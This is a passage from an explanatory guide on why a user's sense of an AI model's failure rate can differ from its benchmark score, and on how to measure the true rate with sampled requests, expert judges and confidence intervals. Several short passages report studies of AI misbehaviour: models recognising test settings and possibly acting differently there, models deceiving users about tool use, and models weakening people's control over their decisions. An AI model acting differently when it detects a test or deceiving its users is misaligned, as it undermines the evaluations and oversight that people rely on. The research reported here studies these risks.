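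A known record of better performance may overcome some of that resistance. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data that other researchers had used to argue that patients always prefer a human. They found that people preferred the human only when the two providers had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better. This supports the idea that perceived capability matters, but raises doubts about whether people must also see a task as impersonal before they will prefer AI.

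*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion was weaker in more realistic experiments. It also shrank over time, from an average of −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards, and was close to zero in the most recent years. In the studies from 2020 onwards, people's judgements of performance and competence showed no aversion.

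The effect varies widely between settings. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20 (a strong aversion to AI) to 0.78 (a strong preference for it). The effect also depended on whether the AI was compared with a human expert. Four in five effects came from comparisons with experts, and these averaged −0.27, while comparisons with non-experts averaged 0.01. A person who prefers an expert to an AI may simply believe that the expert is better.

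The two reviews even differ on robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. The second result is fragile because only 13 of the 440 effect sizes in that review concerned robots.

Neither review gives a reason to assume that a user who calls a model unreliable dislikes AI in general. But the reviews don't overturn the 2015 result, because their averages compare AI with humans rather than trust before and after a mistake.

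### When a quick loss of trust is reasonable

Several experiments have found that a system's failures lower trust more than its successes raise it. A careful observer should react this way if failures are rare. In the earlier example, a service failed either 2% or 6% of requests. One failure tripled the odds that the rate was 6%, while one success lowered them by only about 4%, so it would take 27 successes to cancel one failure.

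The same calculation applies to a human colleague with the same two possible failure rates. The stronger evidence for bias in the 2015 studies is therefore that people judged the model more harshly for its errors than they judged humans for larger ones.

People can still have good reasons to treat two advisers differently when they fail equally often. Suppose a colleague and a model each get 5% of requests wrong. All the colleague's mistakes concern tax, which makes up a tenth of the work, while the model's could be on any topic. If checking an answer takes two minutes, catching every mistake in 100 requests takes 20 minutes with the colleague and 200 with the model. Even if the model failed only 2% of the time, someone who needed to catch every mistake would save time by using the colleague. A user who finds the model's errors unpredictable may therefore be objecting to the time spent checking,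 which a benchmark's failure rate doesn't include.

Other influences on trust are harder to justify. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-detection system trusted it less than people who did not interact with it, whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Correcting errors may make them more noticeable. If so, someone who edits a model's drafts could come to trust it less than someone who only reads them, even if the drafts are equally good.

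### Published accuracy and personal experience

A benchmark score affects people's trust, but less so once they have seen how the model performs. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. People made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same model predictions, so any difference in trust came from the stated accuracy.

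After 20 cases, participants learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. The figure they had read at the start affected how often they adopted the model's predictions and how much they said they trusted it, but the effect was smaller after this feedback.

Yin and colleagues then varied the accuracy that people observed. The published figure still affected trust when the model got every case right, but it had at most a very small effect when the model got only 55% right. In a third experiment, observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the published figure. An exploratory analysis suggested that people also trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless its observed accuracy was far below the published figure.

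How much 20 new cases should count against a published score depends on whether they resemble the test cases. The researchers had tested the models on 500 people. A model with 95% accuracy would have been right about 475 times, and adding 16 right answers out of 20 gives 491 out of 520, or 94%. Someone who considers all these cases equally relevant should hardly change their estimate of the model's accuracy.

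But the 20 cases also test whether the published figure applies. A model that was right 95% of the time would make four or more mistakes in 20 cases only 1.6% of the time. After nine mistakes, the published figure is almost impossible to believe for these cases. Even a model that was right 90% of the time would make nine or more mistakes in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 20 cases. So the people who all but ignored the published figure after seeing 55% accuracy were behaving sensibly.

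*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used a similar task but also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Confidence affected whether people believed a prediction was correct, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Accuracy had a consistent effect, and the accuracy people observed had a large one. The paper suggests that people may rely too heavily on the few cases they observe. That would be a mistake if the published test represented the new cases well, but otherwise a small, relevant sample could be the better guide.

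People don't always pay close attention to what a published figure means. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment in which people used a model to help them detect deception. They trusted its predictions more when shown any accuracy figure than when shown none, even if the figure was 50%, no better than a coin toss. Also explaining the 50% as a frequency removed most of this effect. So if someone trusts a model because it has a score, asking how many requests out of 100 they expect it to get wrong may help them see what the score implies.

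### Errors on easy tasks

A user may forgive a model for failing at a difficult proof but not for miscounting the letters in a word. Poornima Madhavan and colleagues reported in 2006 that automated aids lose people's trust when they fail at tasks people find easy. Two later studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, also found that people judged a system less accurate when it failed at something easy.

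People can reasonably take a failure on an easy request as stronger evidence of a defective model than a failure on a hard one. Suppose a sound model fails 1% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, while a defective model fails 10% and 30%. The defective model is then 1.5 times as likely to fail a hard request, but ten times as likely to fail an easy one. If the chance of a defect was 10% beforehand, it rises to 14% after one failure on a hard request and 53% after one failure on an easy request.

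Inferring from a mistake on an easy task that a model is generally unreliable depends on the same tasks being hard for models and people. Researchers call AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because models can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard. A person's mistake in counting letters would suggest carelessness or worse, but the same mistake by a language model may be weak evidence of how well it summarises a contract. Someone whose work includes such tasks should still count the mistake as a failure.

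*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses published in advance. In it, 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. The computer drew a random price for each task. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, wrote a prompt, and received 50 cents if the tool succeeded. A participant's best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them, because a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing a good deal.

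| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Expected reward if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors lowered the bids, as the researchers had expected, but between one error and five the average bid fell by only 6 cents, while the expected reward dropped by 20 (see the last column). In this experiment, people seem to have undervalued a fairly reliable tool and reacted too weakly to the difference in error rate. Low bids may also reflect the effort of writing a prompt, doubts about one's ability to write a good one, or dislike of risk, so misjudgment may not explain the whole gap between bids and expected reward.

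The difficulty of the failed tasks did not significantly affect people's bids. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25. The estimated difference was 1 cent with a standard error of about 1 cent, so the true effect could still be around 3 cents, about as large as the effect of seeing two more errors.

One possible reason this result differs from the earlier ones is that the two most recent of those earlier studies asked people how accurate the system seemed, while Anthis and colleagues asked them to risk money. On a questionnaire about how useful people expected AI to be, errors on easy tasks lowered ratings significantly more than errors on hard ones. People may therefore think less of a tool that fails at simple things without becoming much less willing to use it.

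The pattern of errors was also easy to learn. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, with all the failures at one end, and then saw a summary of how often the tool had failed. Someone who could see that the tool drew complex diagrams well and simple ones badly had little reason to worry about unexpected failures. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may mind unpredictable failures more than failures that differ from a human's, and propose testing this by making the pattern harder to spot.

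Familiarity with AI could matter too. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. This result was corrected for multiple comparisons, but it comes from an exploratory analysis with dozens of them and needs a separate test. If it holds, two people could judge a model differently after seeing the same simple mistake because only one of them expected such mistakes.

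### How people guess what else a model can do

Nobody can try a model on every kind of request, so users have to extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this with what they call the human generalization function:

b(x | x′, f)

This is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing how it answered a different question, x′. Subtracting the person's earlier belief, b(x | f), gives the change that the answer caused:

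Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose someone thinks a model has a 60% chance of solving a calculus problem. If they then see it get an arithmetic problem wrong and lower their estimate to 40%, Δ is −0.2.

To measure these changes, the researchers showed people questions from 79 benchmark tasks and collected 18,972 examples. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's minds. People who see a model answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, have no reason to change their minds about its arithmetic. So the researchers trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those.

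BERT could also predict which answers would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that had not, it scored the first higher 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right. Wrong answers had a predicted 46% chance of changing someone's belief, compared with 32% for right ones. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) adds that participants generalised well about other people but much worse about language models. A person who can invert a matrix can almost certainly add, but that inference is less safe for a language model.

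These beliefs affect reliability because people decide which requests to send. The earlier sum for a user's failure rate used a fixed operational profile. Vafa and colleagues let the profile depend on the model:

success rate in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)), added up over every question x

Here h(x | f) is how often people choose to ask model f question x, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that correctly answers every question another model does can have a lower success rate than that model only if h differs between the two.

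Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A can only do arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as A on every question. Suppose a user has 60 arithmetic questions and 20 on each kind of calculus. After seeing A fail at calculus, the user gives it only the arithmetic. But after seeing B succeed at multivariable calculus, the hardest of the three, they assume it can do all the questions, including the single-variable calculus.

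| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark of all 100 questions | 60% | 80% |
| Questions the user gives it | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 20 |
| Success rate in use | 100% | 80% |

The user would truthfully report that A never fails and B fails one time in five, which reverses the benchmark's ranking. But B also gave 20 more right answers than A. Whether B served the user worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with how much a right one helps.

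The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker than the example suggests. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would form. For a user who relied on a model whenever they thought it was more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched those predicted beliefs best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

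That reversal is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so much of it could be due to chance. It also relies on predictions of what people would believe about a model after seeing one answer, and the models are now old. Regular users see many more answers and can learn a model's weak points. But the general argument that a more capable model can produce more failures in use, by encouraging people to try riskier requests, doesn't depend on these scores.

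A user who distrusts a high-scoring model can therefore check whether most of its failures come from requests they gave it only because it had done well at something related. If so, they can stop sending those requests and keep using the model for the rest. This check is more useful than deciding whether the model is reliable overall.

### Updates that break what users relied on

What a user learns about a model's strengths can become outdated when the operator improves the model. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied this with people who received yes-or-no advice from an AI, for instance on whether a product was defective. Rechkemmer and Yin write that people's trust can depend, among other things, on how compatible an update is with their earlier experience.

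One measure of compatibility is the share of requests the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version succeeds on 90% of requests, and a user has learned that all its failures involve long tables. The user checks answers that involve long tables and accepts the rest. The new version succeeds on 94% of requests but fails on 5% of the requests the old version got right.

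| Per 100 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| Right before and after the update | 85.5 |
| Wrong before, right now | 8.5 |
| Right before, wrong now | 4.5 |
| Wrong before and after | 1.5 |

The failure rate has fallen from 10% to 6%, and a benchmark with the same mix of requests would correctly show an improvement. But if the user goes on checking only the long tables, the number of wrong answers they accept rises from none to 4.5 per 100 requests. They would also be right to complain that the update made the model less dependable. The published four-point gain is 8.5 new successes minus 4.5 new failures, and readers can't work out either number from the score. The people whose software broke when GPT-4 began adding formatting marks to its code had a similar complaint.

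It is reasonable for users to be more cautious after an update until they have rechecked the kinds of request for which they used to accept answers without checking. Continuing to expect failure is harder to justify once the new version has passed those checks many times. Operators could help by reporting, alongside a new version's overall score, how many tasks it fails that the previous version completed successfully.

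### Users who are kinder than the measurement

People's impressions can also be too favourable. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated the reduction at 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

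The trial measured time, not wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the developers overlooked failures. They also couldn't see the slowdown directly, because they knew how long a task took with AI but had to guess how long it would have taken without it. Anyone who says that a model saves them time has to make the same guess. Suppose a task took 71 minutes with AI. It would have taken about 60 minutes without AI, based on the trial's average slowdown, but a developer who believed that AI had saved 20% would have guessed 89.

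The sample was small, the developers knew their projects unusually well, and the tools dated from early 2025, so the 19% should not be applied to current models. METR began a larger follow-up later that year and reported on it in February 2026. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

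Both intervals include no effect, and METR considered the new data unreliable because developers had become less willing to work without AI, although their enthusiasm for it had been a poor guide to the time it saved them a year earlier, in early 2025. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the follow-up underestimated its benefit.

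## A measurement that both verdicts can be checked against

If the earlier checks explain only part of a disagreement, or suggest several causes without showing how much each one matters, someone has to collect new data. The benchmark's verdict and the user's are based on different requests and answers, so neither can be used to correct the other. A better measurement is to have the user and independent experts judge the same answers to a random sample of the user's own requests. The experts' judgements give an estimate of the true failure rate, and comparing them with the user's gives the user's hit and false-alarm rates.

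### Writing the claim

The assessor first writes down the claim the data must support. In Zhao's example, a company uses a model to answer customers' billing questions. It accepts a version of the service only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure in a billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. Serious failures might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information, or a false report that the dispute is resolved. Zhao chose the 2.5% only as an illustration.

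The claim also needs a rule for scoring conversations that end without an answer. If customers abandon 5% of conversations, counting them all as failures adds about five percentage points to the failure rate, which is twice the threshold. An assessor who chooses the rule after seeing the results can therefore determine the verdict.

The unit used to count errors matters just as much. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of the claims in gpt-5-thinking's responses were wrong, and that 4.8% of responses contained a major wrong claim. The average response made about 7.5 claims, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one. The same responses could therefore have a failure rate of 5% or nearly 30%, depending on whether minor errors count.

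Zhao's threshold determines how many conversations the company must test. The company needs 119 independent conversations if none contains a serious failure, because 0.975^119 is just under 5%. With three failures, it needs about 310.

| Serious failures allowed | Independent conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |
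| 3 | 308 | 63% |

The smallest test takes the least work, but it would reject a service with a true rate of 1% seven times in ten. The company also has to choose a row in advance. If it starts with 119 conversations and moves down a row whenever the service fails the test, the chance of passing a service with a true rate of 2.5% rises from 5% to 11%.

A service can fail the test even if its true rate is below the threshold. In Zhao's illustration, the threshold is 2.5%, the estimated rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The service fails because the upper bound is above the threshold, although the true rate may well be below it. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need roughly 1,400 conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

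### Sampling real requests

The sample should come from the user's actual requests, not just those they remember or choose to report. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that collects ChatGPT conversations along with the user's account of their purpose and the result. In a two-week pilot, 25 college students supplied 194 usable conversations, 23% of which failed to meet the student's goal. But the researchers had asked for conversations "worth reflecting on", so the failure rate across all the students' conversations could be higher or lower.

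The pilot also shows why the assessor should draw whole conversations instead of single messages. Students sent an average of 6.1 messages in failed conversations and 3.1 in successful ones, so failed conversations made up 23% of all conversations but supplied about 37% of the students' messages.

When a test uses real requests, the model is also less likely to recognise it as a test and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked a model to judge whether records of GPT-5.2's work came from tests or from ordinary use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

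It is better to sample conversations as the user works than to use an old chat history, which is easier to get but may contain answers from an earlier version of the service. The extension could select one new conversation in five at random, after the user has typed the first request and before the answer appears, so that the user can't pick the easy ones. This also keeps the user's own account and settings, which matters because Wang and colleagues found that personal accounts and the API give different answers. Running a few hundred of the benchmark's tasks through the same account would show whether the published 5% holds there.

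### Recording the user's prediction and verdict

For each selected request, the user first writes down its purpose and how likely they think a good answer is. After reading the answer, they record whether it failed and why. Recording the prediction first means the result can't change how they remember their expectations. It also shows whether they can foresee failures. If they give the same 90% to requests that fail and requests that succeed, they have no basis for deciding which requests to send.

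A satisfaction rating can't replace the verdict. The students in the pilot rated their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, and even the failed ones averaged 3.02. One student gave a 4 to a conversation that "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time".

Asking people for a verdict may make them read more carefully than usual, which would raise their hit rate. The assessor can test part of this effect by asking for predictions on only a random half of the selected requests and comparing how often the user flags answers in each half. Recording a second verdict two weeks later, alongside the first, would capture errors that the user notices late.

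### Having experts judge every answer

The experts should judge the answers the user accepted as well as those the user flagged, without knowing which are which. If they check only the flagged answers, they can count the user's false alarms but not the errors the user missed.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how many AI failures users don't mention. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong, and only 12% of the failures were plainly visible.

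The 79% doesn't measure how many errors users overlooked, because some users may have noticed the failure and left. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which they could object. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests, and found failure rates below 10%, with most failures still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so it was nearly inevitable that most of their failures would count as invisible. The study is still good evidence that complaints alone would miss a large share of failures.

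Experts need to see the user's stated purpose but not the user's verdict. In the student pilot, the most common failure was misunderstanding the request, and such an answer can look fine to someone who doesn't know what the user wanted. The user and the experts should also agree on the standard beforehand and try it on a few answers outside the sample. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model scored poorly on hateful content because the scorer counted requested translations of such text as failures, although the company's rules allow them.

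Two experts should judge each answer, with a third to settle disagreements. The assessor should report how often the first two disagreed, because a rate based on a standard that experts can't apply consistently deserves less weight.

### Repeating and rewording requests

Some of the sampled requests should be sent to the service again in new sessions, both word for word and reworded. Exact repeats show whether a failure recurs, and rewordings show whether the user's phrasing contributed to it.

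The hard part is choosing realistic wordings. Zhao cites a study in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, varied by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This shows how much the format can matter, but not how often users choose a bad one. Zhao suggests taking alternative wordings from users' past edits and from the ways different people naturally phrase the same request. Someone must also check that each version has the same acceptable answers, because very similar sentences can mean different things.

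Repeating a request adds less information than sending a new one. If the assessor sends 200 requests five times each, and the outcomes for the same request have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 238 independent ones.

### Reporting the uncertainty and the spread across users

The measured rate needs a confidence interval that allows for related failures. One common method, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates forms the interval. If several users take part, the assessor should resample users instead, keeping each user's conversations together, because those conversations are related too.

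The same method can account for uncertainty about a scorer's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to decide whether items in different reviews of a paper were similar. In a check against known answers, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers corrected its results for these error rates. They calculated the interval by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, varying the judge's error rates each time.

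An average over users can hide large differences between them. If 40 out of 50 users have a failure rate of 2% and the other ten have a rate of 17%, the average is 5%, the same as if every user had a 5% rate. But part of any observed spread is luck. If every user had a true rate of 5% and made 40 requests, their observed rates would still have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 5 points, the standard deviation of the true rates is about 3.6, because variances add (25 − 11.9 = 13.1, whose square root is 3.6).

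*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, to estimate how much users' preferences differ. For 53% of users, the model predicted to suit them best was not the average favourite, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But giving each user their predicted best model beat giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro only 55% of the time. Users' preferences differed, but the choice between good models made little difference to many of them. The estimates cover what users prefer, not how often the models fail them.

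### Saying when the result expires

Evidence about one configuration of a service may not apply to the next. Pan and colleagues say engineers should document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. Repeating the full measurement after each change would be impractical for a chat service that changes every few weeks. Zhao proposes light monitoring between fuller assessments, with a review date and a list of changes that would require an earlier review. Users can't see every change, so the review date matters even if nothing seems to have changed.

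The result also goes out of date when the user's work or the scoring changes. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The model had not changed, but anyone who relied on the earlier scores needed to know about the revision.

People's standards can change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. The share of votes rating both answers as bad averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among repeat voters, identified by network address. The rise persisted after controlling for the prompts' language, type and difficulty, but the data did not include the prompts' text, so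 harder requests may still explain some of it.

A user who judges a model more harshly in December than in June may therefore be applying a higher standard to the same service. To check, the assessor can mix saved answers from June into the December batch. If the user rejects more of the saved answers than they did in June, their standard has risen. Chen and colleagues made a similar correction by measuring the drift on other unchanged models, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

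### The running case with invented numbers

Suppose the measurement gives these invented results for the user who says the model gets one request in eight wrong. The model fails 4% of short tasks and 14% of long ones. Short tasks make up 90% of the benchmark but only 60% of the user's work. The user's natural wording raises the failure rate by a quarter. The user flags 70% of wrong answers and 6% of right ones.

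| What the rate describes | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's tasks | 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% | 5.0% |
| The user's mix of tasks | 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% | 8.0% |
| The same mix in the user's wording | 8% × 1.25 | 10.0% |
| What the user perceives | 0.7 × 10% + 0.06 × 90% | 12.4% |

The same model can produce both the user's "one in eight" and the benchmark's 5%. Its true failure rate for this user is 10%, twice the benchmark's figure, so the complaint is largely justified. But out of 1,000 answers, the user would flag 124, of which 54 are right, and would miss 30 of the 100 wrong ones.

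It is tempting to say that the task mix explains 3 points of the gap, wording 2 and the user's judgement 2.4. Those shares depend on the order of the calculation:

| Order in which the causes enter | Task mix | Wording | User's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, wording, judgement | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Wording, mix, judgement | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| Judgement, mix, wording | 1.9 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The user's judgement accounts for more of the gap when it is added first, because there are more right answers to flag by mistake at a failure rate of 5% than at 10%. The causes added later then account for less, since the user notices only part of any increase in failures. Averaging over all six orders gives about 2.7 points for the mix, 1.3 for wording and 3.3 for judgement. That is a reasonable convention, but no single split is correct. It is safer to report the rate at each stage and what would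 happen if one cause changed. For example, if the user never misjudged an answer, the perceived rate would fall from 12.4% to 10%.

A real study would give less certain results. Suppose it covers 200 independent requests, and the experts find 20 wrong answers. The user flagged 25 answers, 14 of which were wrong.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 20 of 200, or 10% | 6% to 15% |
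| Hit rate | 14 of 20, or 70% | 46% to 88% |
| False-alarm rate | 11 of 180, or 6% | 3% to 11% |

This is enough to show that the benchmark's 5% is too low for this user, but not to establish the effect of wording. If plain wording had produced 16 failures instead of 20, the clearest case would be that four requests succeeded only with plain wording and none failed only with it. Even then, chance alone would produce a result at least as one-sided 12.5% of the time.

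### Cheaper measures and what they miss

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are easy to provide, but few people press them. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) describes a tool that explains why software tests failed. The tool received feedback on about 0.23% of its findings. Of the programmers who rated a finding on their own code, 63% called it helpful. If programmers who got an unhelpful finding were three times as likely to respond as those who got a helpful one, the true share of unhelpful findings would be about 16%. If they were a third as likely, it would be about 64%.

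User approval can also be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI model might weaken a person's control over their own beliefs or decisions. These received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

Retries and edits in the logs cover far more people because nobody has to volunteer an opinion, but they are harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) notes that a user may react negatively because of a poor prompt or a refusal, as well as a bad answer. In the student pilot, 30% of conversations with follow-up messages failed, compared with 12% of those without, so most conversations with follow-ups still succeeded.

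*CodeReviewBench* (2026) evaluated AI code review tools in two ways. It tracked how developers responded to the tools' comments on more than 500,000 proposed code changes, and it checked the tools' comments against an expert-made list of the problems in 50 changes. The two methods ranked tools similarly for precision, the share of a tool's comments that were worthwhile, with a rank correlation of 0.69. There was almost no correlation (−0.05) between their rankings on a combined score that also counts the problems a tool missed. Logs can show whether developers acted on a comment, but they contain no reactions to problems the tool didn't comment on.

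Test scores may not predict these signals well either. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports 18 correlations between test scores and measures of live use. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study could easily have missed a real relationship, because it covered so few candidate models and some had nearly equal scores. In one case, models with higher test scores showed users more suggestions, and users also dismissed more of them.

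Arenas collect votes on real requests without revealing the models' names. They are better at comparing models than at measuring how often one fails. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat while complaints about both answers rose. The preferred answer also may not be correct. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which covers about 137,000 votes from the French arena Compar:IA, warns that users may respond to presentation as well as substance. For *Search Arena* (2025), three experts checked 100 votes. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations for factual errors and found two in which the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes.

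Private test sets deal with a different weakness, the chance that a model has seen the questions before. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) released 24 of the 100 programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and kept the other 76 private. They chose tasks that were difficult for leading models, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often models fail at ordinary programming work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building a private set in the same way as a public one and comparing a model's scores on both. A large gap suggests that the public score is inflated, though small differences between the two sets can also contribute. If the public test has the wrong mix of tasks for a user, a private set built the same way has the same problem.

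AI companies can come closest to a direct measurement because they have records of how people use their models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After each release, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in actual use. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

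Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this doesn't show whether the predictions were consistently too high or too low. A forecast that was three times too low for every kind of misbehaviour would have a correlation of 1. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Overall, the method was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The study left out business customers, the API, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so a lawyer who uploads contracts all day would learn little from it.

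Production data can also be deliberately unrepresentative. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports error rates on difficult examples from real conversations and warns that these rates "are not representative of average production traffic". How well such a figure estimates the failure rate in ordinary use depends on how the company selected the conversations.

### Privacy, expert cost and rare failures

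The full procedure requires users to show their requests to strangers, though they can remove names, use experts from their own organisation, or withhold some requests. Withholding requests makes the failure rate less certain. If a user holds back 20% of the sample and 10% of the rest fail, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. Using public conversations avoids the privacy problem, but they are less representative. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

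Having two experts each spend 15 minutes on each of 200 answers would take 100 hours, which is expensive. They could save more than half that time by judging all 25 flagged answers and a random 50 of the 175 that the user accepted. But each error they found among the 50 would represent 3.5 errors, so a single answer would change the result considerably. In the example above, finding one, two or three errors would put the user's hit rate at 80%, 67% or 57%.

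An AI judge can do most of the marking if experts measure its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to the judge's verdicts and calculates an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one of the paper's examples, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Even with unlimited AI-marked answers, it takes about 200 expert-marked ones to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points, and an interval of that width could still contain both 5% and 12.5%.

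The experts also have to mark answers from the model being measured. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting a judge's results with error rates measured on another model's answers can be misleading, especially if the judge is poor at telling right from wrong. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong answers, and its false-alarm rate is 2% on an old model's answers but 4% on a new one's. If the new model's true failure rate is 10%, using the old false-alarm rate would give an estimate of 12%. A company that compared the two models this way might reject an upgrade because of the judge's mistakes.

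A random sample of practical size cannot establish that very rare failures are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that a disastrous error occurs less than once in 10,000 requests, an assessor would need to sample about 30,000 requests and find no such error. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

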